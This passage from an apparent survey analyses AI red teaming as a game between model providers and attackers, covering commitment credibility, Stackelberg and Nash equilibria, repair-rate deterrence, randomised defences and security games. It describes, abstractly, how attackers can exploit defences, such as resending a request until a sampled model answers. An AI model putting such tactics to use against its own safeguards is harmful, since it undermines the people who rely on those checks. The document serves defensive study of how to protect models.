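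### What makes a commitment credible?

Conitzer says that a Stackelberg model requires a commitment that the leader can't go back on and that the follower sees before moving. An announcement isn't enough if the leader would prefer to do something else when the time comes, because the follower will expect the leader to change course.

Released weights come closest to meeting both requirements, but attackers can retrain their copies to stop refusing. The developer is therefore committed to a policy that the attacker can change.

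Fixed weights commit the provider of a hosted model until the next update, which may be long enough for an attacker to treat the model's behaviour as settled. But they don't commit the provider to anything if it can change, within minutes, a filter that decides which requests get through.

Published rules usually leave the provider some discretion. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) models this kind of partial commitment, in which the leader publicly restricts itself to some of its actions and then both players choose at the same time. In the dual-use game, the provider doesn't need to commit to an exact answering rate. If it binds itself never to answer more than 29% of these requests, attackers prefer their alternative at any rate within that limit. With no attackers, the provider wants to answer as much as the rule allows, so it answers 29% and earns 0.203. An upper limit is enough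 because the provider is only tempted to answer more. The provider must still stand to lose by breaking the rule, for instance because an outside auditor checks compliance.

Repeated probing lets attackers check the policy for themselves, and it can also give the provider a reason to keep to it. Suppose attackers check the answering rate once per period. If they ever find the provider answering everyone, they stop trusting it, and both sides play the no-commitment equilibrium from then on. By relaxing, the provider earns 0.7 for one period and 0 in every later one, instead of 0.203 in each. Let $\delta$ be the value it puts on a payoff one period later, relative to the same payoff now. Keeping to the policy is worth at least as much as relaxing it if

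$$\frac{0.203}{1-\delta}\ge 0.7,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta\ge 0.71 .$$

A provider that cares moderately about the future would therefore keep its rate at 29% even though nothing forces it to. This requires that nobody knows when the last period will be. Otherwise the provider would relax in the last period, and the commitment would unravel from the end, as in the chain-store game.

However, probing can also weaken the defence. If the model decides independently each time whether to answer, and answers 29% of the time, an attacker who sends the same request ten times has about a 97% chance of getting an answer. To deter attackers who can try ten times without penalty, the defender would have to answer no more than about 3.5% of requests. The provider can avoid this by deciding only once for each user, but this works only if users can't easily open new accounts.

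Silent updates undermine both of Conitzer's requirements. Attackers who measured the rate last month don't know whether it still holds, and the provider can benefit for longer from relaxing its policy before anyone notices. If attackers take four periods to notice the change instead of one, the provider keeps to its policy only if $\delta$ is at least 0.92.

Adaptive filters can undo a commitment without anyone deciding to. Suppose a provider retrains its filter every night to make the fewest serious mistakes on recent traffic. While attackers stay away, that traffic is all benign, so the filter learns to let everything through. The attackers return, the filter learns to block them, and the process starts again. The provider could prevent this by capping the answering rate at a fixed level, however quiet the traffic has been. The filter could still tighten in response to attacks, since expecting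 it to tighten gives attackers no additional reason to attack.

A filter that retrains nightly fits the defender-led model only if the provider has committed to limits on how the filter adapts and attackers know those limits.

### Is Stackelberg equilibrium a separate concept?

Adding the commitment as an opening move turns a Stackelberg equilibrium into a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game. Conitzer accepts that this always works but argues that researchers should still study Stackelberg equilibrium separately.

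In his example, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, because it earns 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower replies with Left, and both get 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better by committing to play Down 51% of the time and Up otherwise. Right is still the follower's best reply, and the leader averages $0.49\times 3+0.51\times 2=2.49$. If the leader plays Down exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader averages 2.5 if the follower chooses Right.

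A tree can represent commitment to a mixed policy by giving the leader an opening move for each possible mixture. The follower sees the mixture but not the action drawn from it. If the follower could see the action, it would respond to that, and the leader could get no more than 2. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of this tree, the leader commits to even odds and the follower chooses Right. The dual-use game works the same way. The defender can get arbitrarily close to 0.21 by answering slightly less than 30% of requests, so no equilibrium can give it less than 0.21. In equilibrium, attackers must therefore stay away when the defender answers exactly 30%.

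Conitzer's first objection to relying on this tree is that it has infinitely many branches, so a computer can't store it. One could keep only the mixtures whose probabilities are whole percentages, but a leader with ten fixed policies would still have about 4.3 trillion of them. Working with the original payoff table is much faster. For each response $b$ that the follower could give, one finds the leader's best mixture among those that make $b$ a best response. Let $p_d$ be the probability of the leader's fixed policy $d$. The problem is to

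$$\text{maximise}\;\sum_d p_d\,u_D(d,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d p_d\,\big[u_A(d,b)-u_A(d,b')\big]\ge 0\;\text{ for every response } b',$$

where the probabilities $p_d$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Each of these is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently, and the leader picks the best of the results. In the dual-use game there are two. If attackers are to stay away, the defender maximises $0.7a$ subject to $a\le 0.3$ and gets 0.21. If they are to send the request, it maximises $-0.5a$ subject to $a\ge 0.3$ and gets −0.15. It chooses the first.

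Conitzer also argues that the enlarged tree hides connections between solution concepts. With the original payoffs, the claim that commitment never hurts a leader who can randomise compares two solutions of the same game. If Stackelberg equilibrium is only a subgame-perfect equilibrium of another game, the claim has to compare solutions of two different games. Keeping the original payoffs also makes the link with correlated equilibrium easier to see. Combining the linear programs into one gives the conditions for a correlated equilibrium, without those that apply to the leader. Removing conditions can't lower the best achievable payoff, so the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, which is one of von Stengel and Zamir's results.

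These are good reasons to keep the separate name for calculation and comparison. But the enlarged tree has an advantage for choosing a model of a real system, which Conitzer partly concedes when he says the tree may be the easiest way to justify the concept. The tree shows the leader's opening move explicitly, so a researcher has to ask whether the provider really has such a move and whether attackers can see it. Two researchers who disagree about whether to use Stackelberg or subgame-perfect equilibrium may only disagree about the answers to those two questions.

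### Commitment in conversations with several turns

In a multi-turn conversation, a leader can commit to replies that it hopes never to give, which gives it more power than subgame perfection allows, as in the account-closing example. Committing to random replies can help further. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) gives an example in which a leader gets 2 by committing to fixed moves and 2.8 by committing to random ones.

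But a Stackelberg equilibrium may put almost no constraint on the leader's replies on branches that are never reached. In one of Farina and colleagues' examples, the leader can take 5 immediately or pass the move to the follower. The follower should then end the game, which gives the leader 10 and the follower 1. If the follower mistakenly continues, it gets 0, and the leader chooses between 0 and 1 for itself. Planning to choose 0 there can still be part of a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader doesn't expect the follower to make that mistake. Nash equilibrium has the same problem with unused prompts.

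Farina and colleagues deal with such cases using Selten's method of letting players "tremble", which, like sequential equilibrium, relies on small chances of mistakes that shrink to zero. In the account-closing example, if the provider closes the account with probability $q$ after a probe, the attacker gets $(1-q)-q=1-2q$ from probing, so any $q$ of at least ½ deters it when ties go the provider's way. Without mistakes, all of these threats are equally good for the provider. If the attacker occasionally probes by accident, however, the provider loses $(1-q)+2q=1+q$ each time, so it prefers the mildest threat that works, which is closing the account half the time, though it still wouldn't want to carry out that threat.

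Farina and colleagues also find that trembles don't combine well with the strong tie-breaking rule. Suppose a follower can end the game with 1 for each player or pass the move to the leader, who can then take 10 and give the follower 1, or leave both with 0. If the leader commits to taking 10, the follower is indifferent, and under the strong rule it passes, so the leader gets 10. But if the leader makes a mistake once in a thousand times, passing is worth only 0.999 to the follower, so it ends the game and the leader gets 1. The same happens however small the chance of a mistake, as long as it isn't zero. A language model that samples its replies can't usually rule out such mistakes, so a developer shouldn't count on a payoff that depends on an exact tie.

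Their paper solves this by using the broader definition, which allows any rule for breaking ties. They prove that as mistakes become rarer, the Stackelberg equilibria of the game with mistakes always approach a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) develops a version in which the players allow for their opponent's future mistakes but not their own.

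Finding the best commitment can be much harder in a game tree than in a payoff table. Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in a general game tree is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Farina and colleagues extend this result to Stackelberg equilibria with any tie-breaking rule. They prove it by turning a logic puzzle into a game. The leader's moves assign "true" or "false" to each variable, and the follower can profit from any clause that the assignment doesn't satisfy. The leader can get a payoff of 1 only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast method for finding the best commitment would also solve the puzzle quickly.

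The difficulty of computing an optimal commitment depends on the type of game. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) gives efficient algorithms for four cases, including mixed commitment in two-player game trees where both players see every move and there are no chance moves. The problem becomes NP-hard if the tree includes chance moves or hidden information. A red-teaming conversation with hidden intent has both, because chance decides the user's type and the defender can't see it.

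These results concern the worst case, so a particular game with hidden intent may still be easy. For language models, the main obstacle is the size of the game tree, which is far too large even for an algorithm that visits each branch only once. But given these results, a researcher who simplifies a conversation to a few hundred types of prompt and reply may be able to find its subgame-perfect equilibria and still struggle to find the best commitment.

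### Committing to find and repair failures

A provider can also commit to how well it looks for and repairs failures. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study this commitment in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They first ask when continued testing and repair would eventually protect a system against every attack, and then how much a defender should spend on them.

Their coverage theorem starts with $N$ possible attacks and makes three assumptions. In every round, testing has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of finding any given attack that still works. The defender repairs every failure it finds by the next round. Later updates never undo an earlier repair. An attack then survives $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^t$, so the chance that any attack still works is at most

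$$N(1-\epsilon)^t .$$

The probability that at least one attack remains uncovered shrinks to zero as the rounds continue, so the defender eventually covers every attack with probability 1. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having covered them all.

Progress is much faster if one repair protects against a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair fixes only one attack, repairing all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family, this drops to about 29 rounds.

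If the set of attacks keeps growing, for instance because the system accepts longer and longer conversations, the theorem's guarantee is weaker. The defender eventually covers each attack, but at any point there may be some it hasn't covered yet.

The assumptions are hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further fine-tuning can disrupt a model's safety training, which would violate the third assumption. The first requires testing to have a real chance of finding every working attack, but even an attacker model that produces varied prompts may miss some kinds of attack entirely. The theorem also doesn't penalise refusals, so a defender that blocked every prompt would satisfy it at once. To guard against this, the paper proposes checking each update against a growing list of attacks that the system must block and a list of benign prompts that it must let through.

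The second part is a Stackelberg game about a single vulnerability. The defender commits to a discovery rate $m$, at which it finds the vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and a repair rate $\mu$, at which it ends a successful attack. The attacker observes both and chooses how much effort $e$ to spend searching. It finds vulnerabilities at a rate of $r$ per unit of effort, gains $v$ per unit of time while an exploit works, and pays $c$ per unit of effort. If the defender finds the vulnerability first, the attacker gains nothing. Its average payoff is

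$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{re}{re+m}-c\,e .$$

The first fraction is what a successful attack is worth, since it lasts $1/\mu$ on average, and the second is the probability that the attacker wins the race. The first small amount of effort brings in $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit and later effort brings in less. So the attacker doesn't search at all if

$$m\mu\;\ge\;\frac{vr}{c}.$$

This is the paper's main result about deterrence. Because the result depends on the product of the two rates, a defender can compensate for slow discovery with fast repair. Fast repair can also prevent attacks as well as shorten them, because an exploit that will work only briefly may not be worth searching for.

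Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the defender's discovery and repair rates both start at 1, deterring the attacker requires their product to be 4, and each unit of time under attack costs the defender 8. Raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 2. If the defender spends nothing more, the attacker succeeds half the time and the expected loss is 4. By the paper's formulas, the cheapest way to deter the attacker costs about 3.43. The best policy is to raise the discovery rate only to about 1.09 and the repair rate to about 1.63. The attacker then succeeds a third of the time, but spending plus expected loss falls to about 3.03. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on real attacks.

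The attacker always has exactly one best response in this game, so the defender doesn't need a tie-breaking rule. Small errors also matter much less than in the dual-use game. If the product of the rates falls 1% short of what deterrence requires, the attacker succeeds about 0.5% of the time.

A commitment to spend on testing and repair is in some ways more credible than a promise about answers, because a provider that has hired a testing team and built tools for rapid repair can't instantly undo that spending. Attackers can estimate the repair rate from how long earlier exploits lasted, although they have little direct evidence of how quickly the provider finds vulnerabilities internally. In the model, the defender pays once, before the attacker moves, so it can't cut the spending later. But a real provider has to renew its testing budget every year, and a year without attacks may make the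 budget look unnecessary.

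## When do the different concepts recommend the same defence?

In the dual-use request game, the defender answers 30% of requests in both the Nash equilibrium and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. A provider in that position could set its answering rate without knowing whether attackers will observe it, although its payoff would still depend on whether they do. The two equilibria give the same defence in several classes of game, and in some of them the order of commitment doesn't affect the payoff either.

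### When the defender can answer each prompt separately

Take a zero-sum game with finitely many prompts and replies. The attacker sends one prompt $x$, the defender sees it and gives a reply $y$, and the defender earns $r(x,y)$. As before, $M(x)$ is the reward of the best reply to $x$.

If the attacker commits to a prompt first, the defender earns $M(x)$, so the attacker picks the prompt where $M(x)$ is lowest. If the defender commits first, it chooses a policy $\pi$ with a fixed reply $\pi(x)$ to each prompt, and the attacker then picks the prompt on which that policy does worst. The two orders give the same value:

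$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{x}\; r(x,\pi(x))\;=\;\min_{x}\;\max_{y}\; r(x,y).$$

The left side can't be higher than the right, because no policy earns more than $M(x)$ on any prompt $x$. It can't be lower either, because the defender can commit to a policy that gives a best reply to every prompt. That policy earns $M(x)$ on every prompt $x$, so its worst result is the lowest $M(x)$.

Randomising doesn't change the value. The defender's average over replies to $x$ can't exceed $M(x)$. If the attacker mixes prompts, the defender can get an average of several $M(x)$, which can't be below the lowest of them. The minimax theorem already gives equal values when both sides can mix, but this result is stronger because the defender can get the same value with one fixed reply per prompt.

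Backward induction extends the argument to a conversation with a last turn, if both sides see every message and their payoffs are exactly opposed. This is why the choice of leader made no difference in Han and Zhu's game.

Let $v$ be the lowest $M(x)$. All the concepts give the same $v$, but they allow different replies to unused prompts. The last column shows each requirement applied to the drain-cleaning question in the two-prompt game, where $v=0$.

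| Solution concept | Requirement on an unused prompt | Most unsafe answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, attacker leads | None | 100% |
| Nash, or Stackelberg with the defender leading | Average reward of at least $v$ | 50% |
| Subgame-perfect | Best available reply | 0% |

The first row is the weakest because a defender that knows the attacker has committed to one prompt has no reason to prepare for any other. Developers who train only against a published set of attacks are in roughly this position. Nash equilibrium and defender-led Stackelberg equilibrium share a row because, in a zero-sum game, both require only that the defender's policy guarantee $v$.

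### Two prompts that the defender can't tell apart

The proof assumes the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately, but real defences often can't. A filter that reads only the first few thousand words of a prompt must treat two prompts alike if they differ only after that point. A filter that blocks everything close in meaning to a known attack can't allow some of those prompts and block others.

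Suppose a defender can't tell prompt A from prompt B. Answering A costs it 1, refusing B costs it 1, and nothing else costs anything. The game is zero-sum. (It has the structure of the hidden-purpose game, except that the text differs and the defender fails to register the difference.)

A defender that commits to a fixed reply gets −1, because the attacker sends A if the reply is an answer and B if it is a refusal. If the attacker has to commit to a prompt first and the defender knows which one it is, the defender picks the right reply and gets 0, so the order of commitment now changes the defender's payoff by one point.

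Let $a$ be the probability that the defender answers and $q$ the probability that the attacker sends A. The defender's average payoff is

$$-\big[\,qa+(1-q)(1-a)\,\big].$$

This equals −½ at $a=\tfrac12$ whatever $q$ is, and at $q=\tfrac12$ whatever $a$ is. Each side can therefore guarantee −½ even if it commits first, so the order of moves is again irrelevant when both sides can randomise.

Randomising helps less when one mistake is worse than the other. If the defender loses $L\ge 1$ by answering A and still loses 1 by refusing B, the best mix answers with probability $1/(1+L)$ and loses $L/(1+L)$ on average. The best fixed defender always refuses and loses 1. Randomising therefore reduces the loss by 0.5 when $L=1$, but by only 0.01 when $L=99$. This reduction also assumes that the attacker can't keep resending A until it gets an answer, as it could in the dual-use game.

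A language model comes closest to giving a fixed reply under greedy decoding, in which it always produces the most probable next token (a word or part of one). Sampling draws the token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the idealised game, greedy decoding does not hurt the defender on prompts the model can distinguish, and it may remove unsafe replies that the model gives only rarely. On a prompt like A or B, it could turn a defender that refuses 51% of the time into one that always refuses, which the attacker can exploit. Developers who train a model with sampling and deploy it with greedy decoding deploy a different policy from the one they trained.

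A fixed defence can sometimes replace a random one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing the random numbers in advance, running a randomised classifier once with each draw, and taking a majority vote. The resulting classifier is deterministic, and its loss under attack stays closely related to the original's if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. Voting helps when the randomised classifier is right clearly more than half the time on each attack. In the game with A and B, the random defence is right exactly half the time, and any vote produces one fixed reply to both prompts, so the defender loses the full point.

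### Randomised defences against adversarial examples

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. If the attacker can alter a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog until they look the same to the classifier, the classifier is in the same position as the defender facing A and B.

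Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study an attacker who incurs a small penalty for each image it changes, or for the size of the change. They prove that with either penalty, no pair of fixed policies is a Nash equilibrium. Under the per-image penalty, the attacker changes only images close enough to the boundary between two labels to cross it. The strip those images leave then contains only images of the other class, so the classifier should relabel it, which makes a different attack best. Without a penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every image as far as it can towards the boundary and the classifier can't improve.

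The order of moves therefore always matters for fixed classifiers in this game. An attack built for unknown classifiers does strictly less damage than one tailored to a known classifier.

Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture has a strictly better worst case, though the theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. To build the mixture, one finds the best attack on the original classifier, trains a second classifier against that attack, and chooses between the two at random with suitable weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on adversarial examples. Without an attack, the mixture was 80% accurate and the single classifier 83%.

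The 55% is probably too high. The mixture used its first classifier 80% of the time, and an attacker could ignore the second classifier and attack only the first. If the first, which was also trained on adversarial examples, is as vulnerable as the single classifier in the comparison, the mixture's accuracy would be at most $0.8\times 0.42+0.2=0.536$, even if the second classifier never made a mistake. So the test apparently didn't use the strongest attack available. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) argues more generally that such gains give a false sense of security because standard attacks work poorly against random mixtures, and it provides an attack designed for them. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives the conditions under which mixtures do help.

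*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker randomise as well. In its example, half the data has label −1 and sits at 0 on a line. The other half has label +1 and is split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and another only to the right of ½. Each is wrong a quarter of the time without an attack and every time with one. Choosing between them with a coin toss reduces the error rate under attack to ¾, because moving a point at 0 left or right fools only one of the two classifiers. If the attacker always moves those points to the right, the defender can switch to the first classifier and reduce the error rate to ½. The attacker prevents this by choosing the direction with a coin toss.

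The example depends on limiting the defender to those two classifiers. A classifier that always predicts −1 is wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker does. No classifier can guarantee better, because the attacker can move all the points to −½ or ½ so that both labels are equally common at each. Randomisation therefore makes up for a poor set of fixed options here, whereas in the game with A and B no fixed option is good enough.

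Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of commitment doesn't affect the value once both sides can randomise, given a bounded loss and a mild technical condition. Only the side that commits first needs to randomise, since the other can respond with a fixed choice. In their CIFAR-10 tests, mixtures of classifiers beat ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, but training even two classifiers took about four times as long. They caution that precise conclusions are difficult because the experiments require so much computation.

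A provider may not need several networks to run a mixed policy. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* that a game can be well behaved in terms of the functions or probability distributions that two networks compute, even if it is badly behaved in terms of their weights. Red teaming is such a game, because the average reward is linear in the attacker's prompt probabilities and in the defender's reply probabilities. However, the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any network of the same size. Gidel and colleagues prove that a larger network can represent a suitable average of a few smaller ones, so a single pair of networks can come close to an equilibrium in which the order of choice hardly matters. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a pair.

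### Security games

General-sum games have no single value shared by all the concepts, but the concepts can still recommend the same defence. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows this for a model of physical security. Two deployed systems motivated the work: ARMOR, which helps police at Los Angeles International Airport place road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and another that assigns US air marshals to flights.

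In the model, the attacker picks one target and the defender has a limited number of resources, such as patrols. Each player has two payoffs for an attack on each target, one if a resource covers the target and one if none does. Covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A resource follows a schedule, which is a set of targets it can cover together, such as an air marshal's outbound and return flights. The defender's policy determines the probability $c_i$ that some resource covers target $i$.

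Korzhyk and colleagues first prove that the defender's Nash policies are exactly those that minimise what a best-responding attacker can get. Let $a_i$ be the probability of an attack on target $i$, let $D_i$ be how much covering that target helps the defender, and let $A_i$ be how much it hurts the attacker. The defender gains

$$\sum_i a_i\,(c_i-c_i')\,D_i$$

by switching from coverage $c'$ to $c$. Now imagine a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, and rescale the attack probabilities so that each is proportional to $a_iD_i/A_i$. The $A_i$ cancel, so the defender prefers the same coverage as before. The attacker still attacks the same targets, and its payoffs haven't changed. Each Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore corresponds to one in the zero-sum game with the same defence.

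Nash equilibria of a security game are interchangeable, as they are in zero-sum games, which means that the defence from one equilibrium and the attack from another also form an equilibrium. The defender therefore doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the defender's may differ.

Every defence in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash defence if one more condition holds, which Korzhyk and colleagues call SSAS ("subsets of schedules are schedules"). It requires that a resource able to cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. If a Stackelberg defence were not a Nash defence, it would leave the attacker with more than the minimum payoff. The defender could then start from a policy that holds the attacker to the minimum and reduce coverage of the targets the attacker prefers, just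 enough that the attacker still prefers them. Those targets would still be better protected than under the Stackelberg defence, so the defender would do better, which contradicts the assumption that the defence was a Stackelberg one. The proof needs SSAS because the defender can reduce coverage target by target only if resources can cover parts of their schedules.

Without SSAS, the two concepts can recommend very different defences. In one of the paper's examples, a single resource covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4. An attack on target 1 gives the defender at least 9, while an attack on target 2 gives it at most −2. The Stackelberg defender covers targets 1 and 2 only half the time, because more coverage would drive the attacker from target 1 to target 2, and it gets 9.5. A Nash defender takes the attack as given, so it gains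 nothing by covering targets 3 and 4. It always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

The airport system satisfies SSAS because each resource covers one target. Its resources are also interchangeable, and in such games the defender generally has only one Nash policy, which is also its only Stackelberg policy. (The exception is when the attacker's payoff from some covered target exactly equals $E^*$, the lowest payoff to which the defender can hold the attacker.) If the attacker gets $U_i$ from target $i$ when it is uncovered and $C_i$ when it is covered, the policy is

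$$c_i=\frac{U_i-E^*}{U_i-C_i}$$

for every target with $U_i\ge E^*$, and no coverage for the rest. Air marshals must fly complete tours, so their schedules don't naturally satisfy SSAS.

The company that can run either a fraud filter or a filter against a graver harm is in a small security game. Its attacker gains 3 from unblocked fraud, 1 from the unblocked grave harm and nothing from a blocked attack, so $E^*=0.75$ and the formula gives 75% for the fraud filter, as in the Nash equilibrium. Committing to this defence reduces the company's average loss from about 0.91 to 0.25, because the attacker is indifferent between the two attacks and, under the strong rule, always attempts fraud. The formula doesn't include the company's losses, so both concepts would still recommend running the fraud filter 75% of the time if the company lost 1,000 instead of 10 from the grave harm. Their agreement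 is therefore no evidence that the defence is safe.

### Attackers with several targets

The equivalence can also fail when the attacker hits more than one target at once, even if each resource covers only one target. It fails in another of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, where the defender has one resource and the attacker hits two of three targets.

| Payoffs (covered / uncovered) | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
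|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −3 |
| Attacker | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

The defender badly wants to avoid an attack on target 1, but covering it during an attack reduces the loss by only 1. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender's coverage can't influence the attacker, so the defender leaves target 1 open and divides its resource between the other two. The attacker always hits target 1, and the defender's payoff is −12.5. A Stackelberg defender covers target 1 two thirds of the time, which is just enough to move both attacks to the other targets, and its payoff is −5.

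To see how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues varied the number of resources on each side, the number of schedules and the number of targets per schedule. For each combination of settings, they generated 1,000 random games with ten targets and payoffs drawn from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. They then computed a Stackelberg defence for each game and checked whether any attacker policy would form a Nash equilibrium with it.

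With one attack and one target per schedule, the Stackelberg defence was always a Nash defence, as the theorem requires. With larger schedules that violated SSAS, it was not a Nash defence in fewer than 6% of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of schedules grew. With two or three attacks, it often was not a Nash defence, across a wide range of settings. The random payoffs in these games may not resemble real ones, but the results suggest that multiple attacks are a bigger problem than schedules that violate SSAS.

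### Which conditions does red teaming meet?

The formal game of Wen and colleagues comes close to the first case, since the defender sees the prompt and can choose each reply separately under their definition. The attacker's format bonus makes no difference if every prompt can earn it, because the attacker then collects the same bonus whatever it sends. The game in Liu and colleagues' proof also qualifies. In these idealised games, the choice between Nash, subgame-perfect and Stackelberg equilibrium affects only the defender's replies to prompts the attacker doesn't send. This isn't guaranteed in Paulus and colleagues' general-sum game.

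MAGIC's refusal reward complicates this, because it depends on a seed that the defender can't see. Suppose two wordings could each come from a harmful or a benign seed. If the defender refused one wording and safely answered the other, the attacker could use the answered wording for harmful seeds and the refused wording for benign ones, and the defender would earn 0.5 each time. But the attacker can't change the fact that half the training seeds are harmful. A defender that safely refuses both wordings therefore averages $(1.5+0.5)/2=1$ whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can keep the defender from averaging more than 1 by using one wording for every seed. So a fixed defence is good enough in training. If attackers could also choose the kind of seed, they could limit a defender that always refused to 0.5, and the defender would have to randomise to average 1.

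Training doesn't set each of a network's replies separately either. An update that makes the network refuse one request can change its replies to thousands of others, so the equal-value result is an ideal that a large, well-trained model might approach.

Security games are a better fit for the scarce parts of a defence. SSAS holds if a provider has only enough human reviewers to check a small share of conversations and can assign each reviewer to any one category of misuse. It fails if a safeguard can only be switched on for a whole group of categories at once. The assumption that coverage always helps also excludes safeguards that block many benign users, such as refusing every question about chemistry.

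The limit of one attack is the hardest condition to meet, because an attacker can send hundreds of prompts and a red-teaming attacker usually gets credit for every success. Korzhyk and colleagues show that a Stackelberg defence is still a Nash defence against $L$ attacks if SSAS holds, the defence is optimal against both one attack and $L$ attacks, and a one-attack equilibrium with that defence gives each target at most a $1/L$ chance of being attacked. These conditions could hold when there are thousands of equally useful jailbreaks. They are less likely to hold for a provider that fears one outcome, such as help with a biological weapon, far more than the rest. If reviewers rarely stop such an attempt once it has begun, the provider faces the problem in the three-target example, and whether it should concentrate its reviewers on that outcome depends on whether attackers can find out that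 it has done so.

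## What happens when the attacker does not behave as the concept assumes?

Concentrating reviewers on one feared outcome deters attackers only if the attackers know about it, and Stackelberg equilibrium assumes they do. It also assumes that the defender knows the attackers' payoffs and that attackers never make mistakes. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives exact formulas under these assumptions, but warns that noisy observation or partial commitment can erase the practical difference between the defender committing first and both sides moving at the same time.

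### Attackers who may not see the policy

Korzhyk and colleagues propose a game tree for a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can observe its policy. A chance move first makes the policy observable with probability $p_{\text{obs}}$. The defender chooses a policy without learning the outcome, and the attacker then acts, having seen the policy only if it is observable. If $p_{\text{obs}}=1$, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this tree corresponds to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game. If $p_{\text{obs}}=0$, every Nash equilibrium of the tree corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For probabilities between 0 and 1, the defender's best policy may not belong to either kind of equilibrium of the original game.

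In the three-target example, the attacker hits two targets and the defender most fears an attack on target 1. By covering target 1 two thirds of the time, the defender diverts both attacks and gets −5. Suppose that attackers who can't see the coverage expect this policy and also avoid target 1. The defender could then move all its coverage to the other two targets. It would get −3 if the attacker didn't see the change and −12.5 if it did. The move is worthwhile only if

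$$-12.5\,p_{\text{obs}}-3\,(1-p_{\text{obs}})>-5,$$

which means that $p_{\text{obs}}$ must be below about 0.21. So a modest chance of observation is enough to keep the defender to its Stackelberg policy in this game.

Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that if a Stackelberg defence is a Nash defence, it remains an equilibrium defence for every value of $p_{\text{obs}}$. Their argument also applies to the dual-use request game, in which benign users and attackers send the same request and attackers have an alternative worth 0.3. In the equilibrium the proof constructs, the provider answers 30% of requests and earns an average of $0.21\,p_{\text{obs}}$, since it earns 0.21 if attackers see its policy and 0 if they don't.

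### Attackers who see the policy imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which each player chooses S or C. Payoffs are listed with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
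|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both move at once, the leader plays C, because C earns it 1 more than S whatever the follower does, and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's action before moving, the leader plays S, the follower's best response is to copy it, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees the wrong action 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat any sighting of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then get 6 by switching to C, so the follower was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both play C.

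van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's claim depends on ignoring mixed policies. The game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, write it out for a game with the same structure. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$. A follower who sees C then thinks S and C equally likely, so it is willing to randomise. It always plays S after seeing S, and after seeing C it plays S with probability

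$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

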